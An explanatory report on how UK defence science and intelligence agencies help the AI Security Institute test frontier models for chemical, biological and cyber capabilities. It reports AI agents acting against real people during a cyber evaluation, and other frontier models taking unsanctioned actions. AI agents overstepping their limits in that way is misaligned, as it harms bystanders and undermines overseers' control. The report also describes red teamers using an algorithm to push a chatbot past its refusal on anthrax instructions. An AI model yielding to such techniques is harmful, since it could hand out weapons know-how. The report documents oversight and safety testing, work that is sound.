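# How UK defence science and intelligence agencies take part in security testing of frontier AI models

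## The institute, the three agencies and what they test for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Its concerns include chemical and biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. In both areas, AISI draws on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ.

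All of this work is difficult because judging whether a model could help make a weapon or break into a network takes knowledge that states keep secret. The models, meanwhile, belong to private companies that guard them closely before release. If a model writes out a route to a nerve agent, for example, a university chemist can check whether the reactions are sound. It is harder to tell whether the route gets past the point where real weapons programmes have stalled, and the people best placed to judge may not be free to discuss what they know.

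The government gave this as a reason for having a state institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, since these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". Taken literally, that is too strong, because the department acknowledged in the same paper that most evaluations of the leading systems were then taking place inside the companies that build them. A narrower, more defensible claim is that a developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains frontier models, cannot check a model's answers against secrets it has no permission to hold.

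### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. That November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they turned the Taskforce's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, stayed on as chair. The department kept the Taskforce's other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and building British AI capability, as policy work.

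Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he insisted that the institute's work would not change, but its stated scope narrowed. The 2023 plan had listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, as one of four priorities for evaluation, alongside misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control. The 2025 announcement ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and prioritised weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

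The government has since broken up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, July 2026). Documents from before that date place AISI in the old department, as AISI's own website still did at the end of November. The reorganisation also created an "AI Taskforce" to drive government strategy on AI, which is a different body from the Taskforce of 2023.

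The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a public body of its kind. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff. In mid-2026 AISI put its funding at £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to the state's AI supercomputers. It may also receive part of another £500 million from the Budget, mentioned in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That sum also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for AISI.

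In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) recruitment pages listed jobs in a Chem/Bio team and a Cyber and Autonomous Systems team under "risks", and in a Red Team under "solutions". AISI therefore has its own specialists in the fields where Dstl and GCHQ are expert, so a chemical or cyber test with AISI's name on it is not necessarily the agencies' work.

AISI's leadership changed in the second half of 2026. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's Chief AI Officer, had replaced Oliver Ilott and was interim director until August. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described his appointment as likely to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported, and Henry de Zoete became director. De Zoete had been the Prime Minister's adviser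 on AI until July 2024 and, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, led the work of setting up the institute. Nate Burnikell, who ran the safety side of the 2023 Taskforce, became chief strategy officer, although he and de Zoete both signed the November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as "Directors". Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

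Beaumont moved from GCHQ to AISI and back, which is the clearest personal link between the two organisations on the public record. His moves make close cooperation plausible, but they are not evidence that GCHQ staff worked on any particular test.

AISI is not a regulator and has operated as a directorate inside a ministerial department, with no statute of its own. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated at the outset that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for putting a model on the market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out in November that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. When the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, raised AI safety with the companies that month,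 he offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation but did not impose it.

### Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC

Dstl is the Ministry of Defence's science and technology organisation. Its best-known site is Porton Down, near Salisbury, where government scientists have studied chemical weapons since 1916. The work there is now defensive and includes detecting chemical and biological agents, protecting people from them and treating those exposed. In 2018, after Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned in Salisbury, scientists at Porton Down identified the substance as a Novichok nerve agent. Defensive work of this kind requires a detailed understanding of how an agent is made, how it spreads and why attempts to use it fail, and an attacker would want much the same knowledge. Dstl publishes research and annual accounts. In the 2024 to 2025 report, its chief executive described the laboratory's contribution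 to national defence and security in the general terms usual for such reports.

GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), based in Cheltenham, is one of the UK's three main intelligence agencies, with MI5 and MI6. It collects intelligence by intercepting communications and getting into computer systems. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives it this function and a protective one, which includes advising on information security. Both functions depend on knowing about software flaws, sometimes before the software's makers do. In 2018 GCHQ published an outline of how it decides whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for its own use. It does not publish a list of the flaws it keeps, because a flaw loses most of its intelligence value once the maker fixes it. GCHQ could therefore judge a model's hacking skill unusually well, but it has strong reasons not to explain its judgement.

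The NCSC opened in 2016 as the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It publishes guidance, warns of threats, takes reports from victims and helps organisations under attack. The UK government calls it the national technical authority for cyber security, including for AI. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026 that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The MP Liam Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

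The NCSC is part of GCHQ but works far more openly than the rest of the agency. It puts its name to technical papers and its leaders speak at conferences, whereas GCHQ generally neither confirms nor denies what its intelligence staff do. If ministers credit "the NCSC" with helping AISI, readers cannot tell from that wording alone whether the expertise came from the NCSC's own staff or from colleagues elsewhere in GCHQ.

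### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. For chemistry it might be a set of questions with marked answers, and for cyber a practice network that the model tries to break into. The score measures ability under the conditions of the test and can be too low, because a better prompt, more time or an extra tool might have improved the result. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described this problem in 2023 as a gap that opens when evaluators underestimate a system's capabilities.

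Developers add safeguards against harmful use by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and watching accounts for signs of misuse. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that ordinary users never see. Testers need to know about both the ability and the safeguards, because someone might get round the safeguards or steal the model and remove them.

Red teaming is testing in which experts act as an adversary would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AI experts in a government building on Parliament Square in May 2026, trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. They asked for a list of ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm. Getting past a refusal takes skill with AI models, but judging whether the resulting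 instructions would work takes a microbiologist, possibly one who has worked on biological defence.

An uplift study tests whether a model helps people do a task. Researchers give one group a task and ordinary internet access, give a comparable group the same task and internet access plus the model, and compare the results. In an invented example, if 12 of 40 people finish the task without the model and 20 of 40 finish it with the model, the success rate rises from 30% to 50%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Unlike a capability score alone, this comparison accounts for what people could have done without the model. However, uplift studies are slow and expensive, and for weapons the researchers have to use harmless substitute tasks, so someone must judge how closely these resemble the real ones. The result also depends on who takes part, because a model that helps a novice through basic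 laboratory work may add little for a trained scientist.

Much of the knowledge these tests cover is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends. The microbiology behind a vaccine overlaps with the microbiology behind a weapon, and a description of a software flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the intruder who exploits it. A developer can't have its model refuse whole subjects without making it useless to doctors and security staff. Detailed test results are also dual-use, because a precise account of which questions a model answered dangerously well would guide anyone seeking the same answers.

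### Classification and vetting

The UK government classifies its information at three levels according to the damage a leak or theft would do. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector handles every day, including much that is confidential. Staff mark the more sensitive part OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which is not a separate level. SECRET is for information that needs protection against highly capable attackers because its exposure could seriously harm, for instance, military capability or international relations. TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material, whose exposure could cost many lives or threaten national security. Each higher level has tighter rules for buildings, computers and people.

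A person's level of vetting determines what material they may see. Everyone who works in government has a baseline check of their identity, employment history, right to work and unspent criminal convictions. Regular access to SECRET material normally requires Security Check clearance, which adds checks of criminal and security records and of the person's finances. Frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long personal interview, enquiries among people who know the applicant and a much closer study of their finances and private life. The Counter-Terrorist Check is mainly for people whose work brings them close to public figures or to sites that terrorists might attack.

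To see classified information, a person must have clearance and also need the information for their work. A Dstl scientist who knows from SECRET work why a model's answer is wrong, or worryingly accurate, cannot explain why to an uncleared engineer at an AI company, even if it would help the engineer.

### The public evidence

Outsiders learn about the agencies' part in testing from six kinds of source. Official statements, such as the press release of February 2025, establish that ministers wanted AISI to work with Dstl and the NCSC, but not what each organisation did. Published methods explain how AISI designs and scores its tests, except for anything AISI thought too hazardous to publish. Published results appear in AISI's reports and in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Even an accurate score in one of these may not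 show whose expertise went into the questions.

Agreements on access, and the occasions when access breaks down, show which models the government could reach and when, but little about what happened next. Journalists and researchers report scenes and disputes that officials would not volunteer, though a reporter in a government building mostly sees what the hosts choose to show. Parliamentary and legal records are useful because ministers and officials answer for them, but both often refuse to comment on intelligence work.

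These sources are also not fully independent of one another. AISI writes up its own methods and results, supplies facts for ministers' statements and talks to the press, so three documents that agree may all rely on information from AISI. Some sources are out of date, such as the web pages that still placed AISI in its old department. The agencies also have lawful and ordinary reasons to keep their names off a published test, so if a document doesn't mention Dstl or GCHQ, that is only weak evidence that they took no part.

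## What the government says each agency contributes

The government's public statements about what Dstl, GCHQ and the NCSC do for AISI are short, often one sentence in a longer document, so small differences in wording matter. The earliest statements named no agency as a partner in testing. Ministers began to name Dstl and the NCSC in late 2024 and have described their work in different terms. The government mentions GCHQ mostly as the employer of particular people.

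### Statements up to February 2025

In its November 2023 policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology started from the premise that only governments can run national security evaluations. This implied a role for people with secret knowledge, but the department did not identify them. In its list of evaluation priorities, it said that tests of dual-use capabilities, from cyber-crime to chemical and biological science, would "draw heavily" on expertise inside and outside government. For societal impacts, the next item on the list, it named five organisations and programmes whose work it would build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Secrecy may explain the difference, or the department may have had no settled arrangement with the agencies to announce in 2023.

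Two months earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had published its first list of technical partners. It chose Trail of Bits, a private research and consulting firm, for cyber security, and non-profit organisations such as ARC Evals and RAND for other risks. No state agency was on the list. The intelligence agencies did contribute to an official analysis of AI risks, which the Prime Minister published in October 2023 and which included an intelligence assessment, as Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). An analyst can write that kind of assessment, which concerns who might misuse AI and how, without testing a model.

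The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since put the 2023 premise more modestly, listing national security among the "additional benefits" to governments when state bodies carry out evaluations. That wording allows for others to carry them out too.

In January 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered a written question in the House of Lords about the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a joint research programme the government had launched two months before. Vallance (2025), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, said that AISI was collaborating with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security affect each other, and that they coordinated "where there are shared objectives". He described research and planning but did not mention testing models.

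When the UK government announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025, it said that AISI "will also partner" with Dstl and others to assess the risks of frontier AI, which suggests that the partnership was new. Ten days later, Peter Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that AISI's scientists and experts "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI (Kyle, 2025). But in a written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) again used the future tense, saying that AISI "will partner" with Dstl.

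Most likely, officials adapted the statement to Parliament from the press release, much of which it repeats, and the collaboration already existed. Hogarth spoke on 14 February of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", which suggests that a partnership was already in place. Dstl and AISI had also both been partners in LASR since November. This evidence does not show when their work on dual-use science began, and the future tense would suit an arrangement that both sides were about to expand.

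Kyle's letter to Onwurah also describes Dstl's help more narrowly than the press release does. Kyle wrote that Dstl helps with capabilities, whereas the press release referred to risks, which also depend on who would use a model, what would stop them and how much harm could follow. Kyle didn't write "chemical and biological" in that sentence, but these are the dual-use sciences for which Dstl is best known, and he had named chemical and biological weapons earlier in the letter as one of AISI's concerns, so it is reasonable to infer that Dstl's work with AISI included them. How the collaboration worked is much less clear. Dstl scientists could have written test questions, marked a model's answers or come to a meeting every few months.

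All three documents of February 2025 use a weaker phrase for the NCSC, saying that AISI would be or was "building on the expertise" of the agency. AISI could do that by reading the NCSC's published guidance. None of the documents names GCHQ, but all mention "the national security community", which presumably includes it. The government gave more detail about the Home Office, announcing that a new criminal misuse team would work jointly with the department and that the team would study the making of child sexual abuse images, among other subjects.

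### Statements since then

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published by 6 May 2025 (techUK, 2025), gives a fuller account of AISI's cyber work. AISI first identifies scenarios in which AI-enabled cyber-attacks could cause significant harm, then defines the abilities a model would need in each scenario and builds tests for them. It names the NCSC and LASR as collaborators on the first step and describes the later steps as its own work. It describes the people who probe models by hand only as "multi-specialist teams" with cyber and AI expertise. Some of them could come from the NCSC, but the NCSC's stated contribution is to help decide which attacks deserve attention. The NCSC has also published technical work jointly with AISI.

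AISI was less open about Dstl. It listed Dstl among the government partners that give it insight into existing threats, but left out its work on dual-use science, the field in which Kyle had credited Dstl with a part. AISI's only explanation, which applied to the whole document, was that the work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and aims. It described the listed partners as having expertise in "AI and cyber risks". This may be loose drafting, but Dstl also does research on AI and cyber security, so it may help with more than chemistry and biology.

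The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (December 2025) accompanied AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of testing. Under "national security coordination", it describes the NCSC and unnamed "defence science agencies" as working closely with AISI to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. It lists testing separately and mentions only AISI there. This is weak evidence that the agencies take no part in testing, because the factsheet is a brief guide for general readers and Kyle had told a committee chair in writing that Dstl and AISI assessed capabilities together. Dstl is the obvious candidate for one of the "defence science agencies", and the government has not named another.

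The statements of autumn 2026 are more concrete, and they mostly concern the NCSC. In August, AISI had reported that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted against real people during one of its own cyber evaluations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened the agents' internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI credited the NCSC with "support" for this effort but did not separate the NCSC's part from that of its own teams. This is a stated contribution to a particular piece of work, but it concerned the security of AISI's testing environment, and the NCSC routinely advises public bodies on their own security.

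In August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called similar incidents with models from OpenAI and Anthropic a "serious reminder" of the risks and urged the use of strong safeguards and real-time oversight (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*, 2026). As the national authority on cyber security, the NCSC would have had reason to comment whether or not its staff had ever tested a model.

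On 12 October the NCSC, AISI and two departments jointly issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which gave AISI the task of evaluating the latest models. The NCSC and AISI were jointly examining how the country should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. The work also covered ways to contain such incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), a report on a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) placed AISI's scientists and engineers in the tradition of the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park, whose organisation later became GCHQ. The comparison praised AISI's staff and did not describe GCHQ's present work.

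Andy Burnham used the two bodies in a similar way when he gave evidence to MPs on 30 November. According to the transcript Byrne published, he cited a letter from AISI for the claim that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and the NCSC for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Reports of real attacks would also help AISI choose realistic tests, but Burnham cited them only as a measure of the threat.

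### Board members, directors and recruits

GCHQ's clearest connections with AISI are through people. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced an expert advisory board with seven initial members, three of whom held senior national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The Taskforce said it included them because several risks from frontier models touched on national security. It did not say how often the board would meet or whether members would see test results.

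Keast-Butler and Collins were still on the board in May 2024, when Hogarth thanked its members for a year of support in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s progress report. By mid-2026 AISI's website described the board as "national security and machine learning leaders" and named only Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, so it is unclear whether GCHQ's director kept a seat. While she had one, AISI could take a problem straight to the head of the agency, which must have made it easier to ask for help. But her seat on an advisory board is poor evidence that GCHQ staff wrote test questions.

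Adam Beaumont had more influence over AISI's work than a board member, since an interim director helps set priorities and a board member only gives advice. AISI called him GCHQ's "former" Chief AI Officer. He later returned to the agency, so his time at AISI looks like a secondment (a temporary loan of staff), but AISI's description does not make clear who employed him. He also spoke about subjects outside GCHQ's usual work, naming AI's mimicry of human behaviour as a major fear in the New York Times article that The Star republished in May 2026.

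The same article described the staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI) as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, some of them from the intelligence agencies, but gave no numbers. AISI itself, however, wrote that its policy, operations and strategy teams had experience in the national security community, and that its technical staff had experience in industry, academia and non-profit laboratories. This suggests that people from the agencies were more typical of the policy, operations and strategy teams than of the teams running the tests, though both accounts are summaries and neither rules out a former GCHQ analyst on the cyber team.

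In *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a researcher on its chemical and biological team to study AI models that design proteins or interpret genetic sequences. AISI listed experience working in or with Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage, equally with experience in public health bodies, universities, AI developers and biotech companies. The team already had virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts. AISI expected the team to work more deeply than ever before with the "security services" and other partners over the following year.

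AISI also required the successful candidate to pass Security Check clearance and then Developed Vetting, the level for TOP SECRET material. AISI explains in its standard text for applicants that only some posts need more than basic checks, so it seems to have expected this researcher to handle highly classified information. This clearance would let Dstl or another agency discuss secret findings with AISI's own biologists, where they had a need to know, instead of keeping every judgement about those findings inside the agency. A recruit who once worked at Dstl would bring experience and contacts, but no automatic right to see its current secret work.

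AISI said in the same advertisement that benefits may differ for people who join on secondment (a formal loan from another employer), so it either takes secondees or is ready to. The 2023 Taskforce named two secondees, both from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. AISI and the agencies have given no figure for secondments between them.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Many of these statements mention LASR alongside the NCSC, so it could easily be mistaken for another body that tests models. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced LASR in November 2024 at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London. The government provided an initial £8.22 million and hoped industry would add more. According to Defence Online, LASR's partners would be the Foreign Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, AISI, the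 Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company. The government also wanted to work with NATO countries and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

This list of partners is the only statement discussed here that names GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and AISI together. The funding is modest, at about an eighth of what AISI put its own funding at for a single year, and it was for the laboratory as a whole, so it doesn't show what any one agency spends. On 11 December 2024, a Foreign Office minister confirmed in a written answer, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, that LASR had "only just started its work" (Doughty, 2024). AISI had been testing models for cyber and chemical and biological abilities since at least that April, so if the agencies helped with those early tests, they did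 so by some other route.

The laboratory's name suggests that it protects AI systems from attack, which is a different job from testing them for dangerous abilities. Suppose a bank uses a model to spot fraud. An attacker might add false examples to its training data so that it ignores certain payments, hide instructions in a document it reads, or steal the model. Protecting the system means preventing these attacks, whereas a capability evaluation tests whether the model could help someone break into the bank's network. A model that resists all tampering could still be very good at hacking.

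The two jobs overlap, since protecting a model from theft also keeps it from people who would strip out its safeguards. Tricking a chatbot into answering a forbidden question is both an attack on an AI system and a first step towards misuse. Official descriptions of LASR reflect some of this overlap. Doughty wrote of enhancing AI security, which sounds like protection, while McFadden wanted the laboratory to assess AI's impact on national security as a whole. AISI credited LASR with helping to identify harmful scenarios for AI-driven attacks, which is part of studying misuse. None of them described LASR running capability evaluations, so when ministers say that AISI works with LASR, that is little evidence that GCHQ or Dstl staff test frontier models.

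### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry, protested against the February 2025 announcement. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, argued that the partnership with Dstl showed the UK government turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. AI companies had recently announced a series of similar moves. Khlaaf argued that such use would itself endanger national security, because hackers can exploit weaknesses in frontier models and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility of AISI investigating these dangers, but feared that superficial checks would pass systems before they were ready, and called for independent evaluation, "insulated from industry partnerships".

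In 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, announced that Khlaaf, then at Trail of Bits, would lead the firm's cyber security work with the Taskforce.

The government's stated purpose answers the first part of the objection. In both the press release and the letter to Onwurah, the government said AISI was working with Dstl to assess models. Kyle likewise told Parliament that AISI's priorities were weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The work on weapons requires people who understand chemical and biological weapons, and in Britain many of them work for the Ministry of Defence. No statement about AISI's partnership with Dstl mentions military use of models, so Khlaaf's inference from the partnership alone goes too far.

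At the same time, the government was pursuing military and intelligence uses of AI. When he launched LASR, McFadden said AI offered intelligence agencies opportunities to collect and analyse information. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government's national security plans for AI would support "AI-enabled defence and security capabilities", and that AISI's work on emerging risks complemented those plans. Dstl serves the armed forces as well as AISI. If its scientists learn from an evaluation that a model is unusually good at chemistry or at writing software, their colleagues on other projects would want to know. None of these government statements about AISI's purpose rules out using its findings for defence projects.

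Khlaaf's worry about industry has firmer support in the same press release. Alongside AISI's new name, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that government agencies would use the company's Claude models and said it would keep working with AISI. The Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from AISI, made the agreement, but the government was still becoming a possible customer of a company whose models its own institute tests. The complete insulation Khlaaf wanted would be hard to achieve while AISI depends on developers' goodwill to see their models before release.

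### Stated roles by agency

None of the official statements from 2023 to 2026 discussed here gives a budget or staffing figure for any agency's work with AISI, or specifies who decides when a model's help with weapons has become too dangerous.

| Agency | Stated role | Source | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl | Collaborates with AISI's scientists to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities"; gives AISI insight into threats | Letter to Onwurah, Kyle; research agenda, AI Security Institute | Staff numbers and budget; whether its scientists run tests, write questions and mark answers, or only advise |
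| NCSC | Provides expertise that AISI builds on; helps identify cyber risk scenarios; supported the security of AISI's test environment; plans with AISI for incidents involving AI agents | Announcement of February 2025, UK government; research agenda, AI Security Institute; security update, AI Security Institute; press release of October 2026, Cabinet Office | Staff numbers and budget; whether its staff build or run cyber tests, or only advise |
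| GCHQ, apart from the NCSC | No stated role in testing; its director sat on the advisory board in 2023 and 2024; partner in LASR | First progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce; fourth progress report, AI Security Institute; launch of LASR, Defence Online | Staff numbers and budget; whether its staff run tests, advise or take no part; whether its director is still on the board |

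## Where secret expertise can enter a model test

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of how the UK tests a model. It covers the whole process, from working out how harm could happen to deciding whether a score is worrying. A weapons scientist or an intelligence analyst could help at every step, but official sources mostly credit the agencies with helping on the first, the risk model.

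### The risk model

A risk model is an explicit account of the steps by which an AI model's ability could lead to real harm. For an attack on a power company, it might start with someone choosing a target, end with a power cut, and list what the attacker must be able to do at each step. AISI designs its tests around such accounts because a model's score for writing code can't be used to judge the danger until someone has worked out what else an attacker needs. AISI acknowledged that a detailed account often depends on "highly sensitive information" about how an attack would proceed and who might attempt it.

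A specialist in biological defence may know where past weapons programmes got stuck because they can read classified records that a university microbiologist cannot. An intelligence analyst may know who is trying to do harm now, how skilled they are and whether they have started using AI. Some of this becomes public in outline. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. But a risk model requires details, such as how far these people have got and what stopped them.

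State bodies take part in this step. The NCSC and LASR collaborate on cyber scenarios, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its May 2025 research agenda that it works with the Home Office, law enforcement and unnamed national security partners to map how criminals might use AI. AISI's safeguards team, which studies how different types of attacker might get round a developer's protections, works closely with the NCSC. The agenda does not cover AISI's work on chemistry and biology, so Dstl's part in risk modelling there is only an inference from the wider partnership. AISI did not say whether its partners shared any secret information.

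### An example with three stages

Suppose a harmful project has three stages, and someone attempting it without AI has a 0.5 chance of completing each of the first two and a 0.1 chance of completing the third. If the result of one stage does not affect the chances at the others, the chance of completing the whole project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If AI model A raises the chance of success at each of the first two stages to 0.9 but doesn't help with the third, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or 8.1%. If model B helps only with the third stage, raising the chance there to 0.5, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%. Model B is more dangerous, but a tester who averaged the success rates of the three stages would score A at 63% and B at 50%. Even perfect help with the first two stages would only bring the overall chance to 10%, because nine people in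 ten would still fail at the third.

A tester therefore has to know which stage is hardest. An outside expert who has only the published literature might believe that the chances of success without AI are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, making the first stage the hardest. The overall chance is still 2.5%, so the expert could not discover the mistake from how often whole projects succeed. But the expert would put the risk with model A at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5%, five times the true figure, and would think that model B made no difference. The test scores are the same whether the first or third stage is hardest. A defence scientist could correct both errors just by identifying the third stage as the hardest, though even that might be secret.

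Real stages are rarely independent, because careful work early may prevent a failure later. If model A's help with the first two stages also raised the chance of success at the third from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance would be 16.2% and A would be the more dangerous model. The example also allows for only one attempt and one route.

The AI Security Institute looks for obstacles of this kind. In the same research agenda, it planned to identify which cyber capabilities were most likely to be "bottlenecks" and to break its risk models for crime into "load bearing activities".

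### Tasks, questions and marking guides

When the real task would be too dangerous to test, AISI may use a safer substitute, called a proxy, and works with experts in the field to check that it is suitable. A university scientist can confirm that a proxy uses the same techniques as the real task, but a weapons scientist might know that the real task is harder at a particular point, or that the proxy leaves out that difficulty. AISI does not name the experts who make these checks, so Dstl's help is plausible but unconfirmed.

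Realistic tests carry their own risks. The agents that acted against real people in 2026 had internet access because the AI Security Institute wanted them to have the same tools as a real attacker.

For quick tests, AISI puts hundreds of questions to a model and marks the answers automatically. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but other kinds of question can give a much more complete picture, according to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. An open-ended question needs a marking guide that lists what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. Secret knowledge could make a large difference to this guide. If the guide's author does not know that a detail is essential, a model can leave it out and still get full marks. If the guide repeats an error from the published literature, a correct answer will lose marks.

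An intelligence analyst could help word the test prompts. AISI wanted them to suit the person in the risk model, and suggested taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. Police and intelligence agencies may know how people planning harm phrase their requests.

The clearest published example of government bodies helping to write questions concerns ordinary crime. The AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with unnamed "UK government partners" on a set of requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some with innocent uses too. One is a request for a way to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing, and writing it takes no secret knowledge. AISI reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set, then ran it on various models.

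A question that contained a SECRET fact would itself be SECRET, so AISI could not send it to a company's ordinary servers. Secret expertise is more likely to shape questions indirectly, for example when someone with clearance reads an unclassified question and says it is too easy. AISI's uncleared staff could act on this advice but could not check the reasons for it.

AISI keeps many of its test questions private, but they don't necessarily contain state secrets. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gives the risk of manipulation as the reason for confidentiality, presumably because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which would be sensible even if university scientists had written all the tasks.

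### Drawing out the model's full ability

Testers call finding out how much a model can really do "elicitation". AISI rewords prompts, changes the model's settings, trains it further on relevant examples (fine-tuning) and gets round its safeguards. It also builds software around the model, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools such as a web browser or make repeated attempts.

This work can change a result considerably. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that a scaffold without these improvements needed. Testers can also make a model look too capable by tuning it on the tasks they will later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

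AI engineers know more about most elicitation work than weapons scientists do, but state expertise could help testers decide how much effort to put into it. AISI aims to use more specialised elicitation where it is worried about determined, well-funded attackers, and an intelligence analyst may know whether such attackers have the staff and computers to do the same. GCHQ's specialists could also equip a model with tools and methods that are not publicly known.

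A more direct approach would be to fine-tune a model on secret material and then test it. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave "secure methods to fine-tune systems with sensitive data" as an example of a tool AISI might develop. It did not specify the data, and there is no public sign that AISI has tested a frontier model this way. AISI has named a private partner for work on elicitation, the company Irregular. In early 2026 they found that testers need to give recent models large token budgets to understand their cyber capabilities.

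### Human baselines and scoring

To interpret a model's score, testers compare it with the scores of other models or people on the same tasks. AISI uses experts or non-experts, depending on the risk model. In its 2024 chemistry and biology tests, the experts could search the web and had up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. For the later Trends Report, AISI used people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. These experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions.

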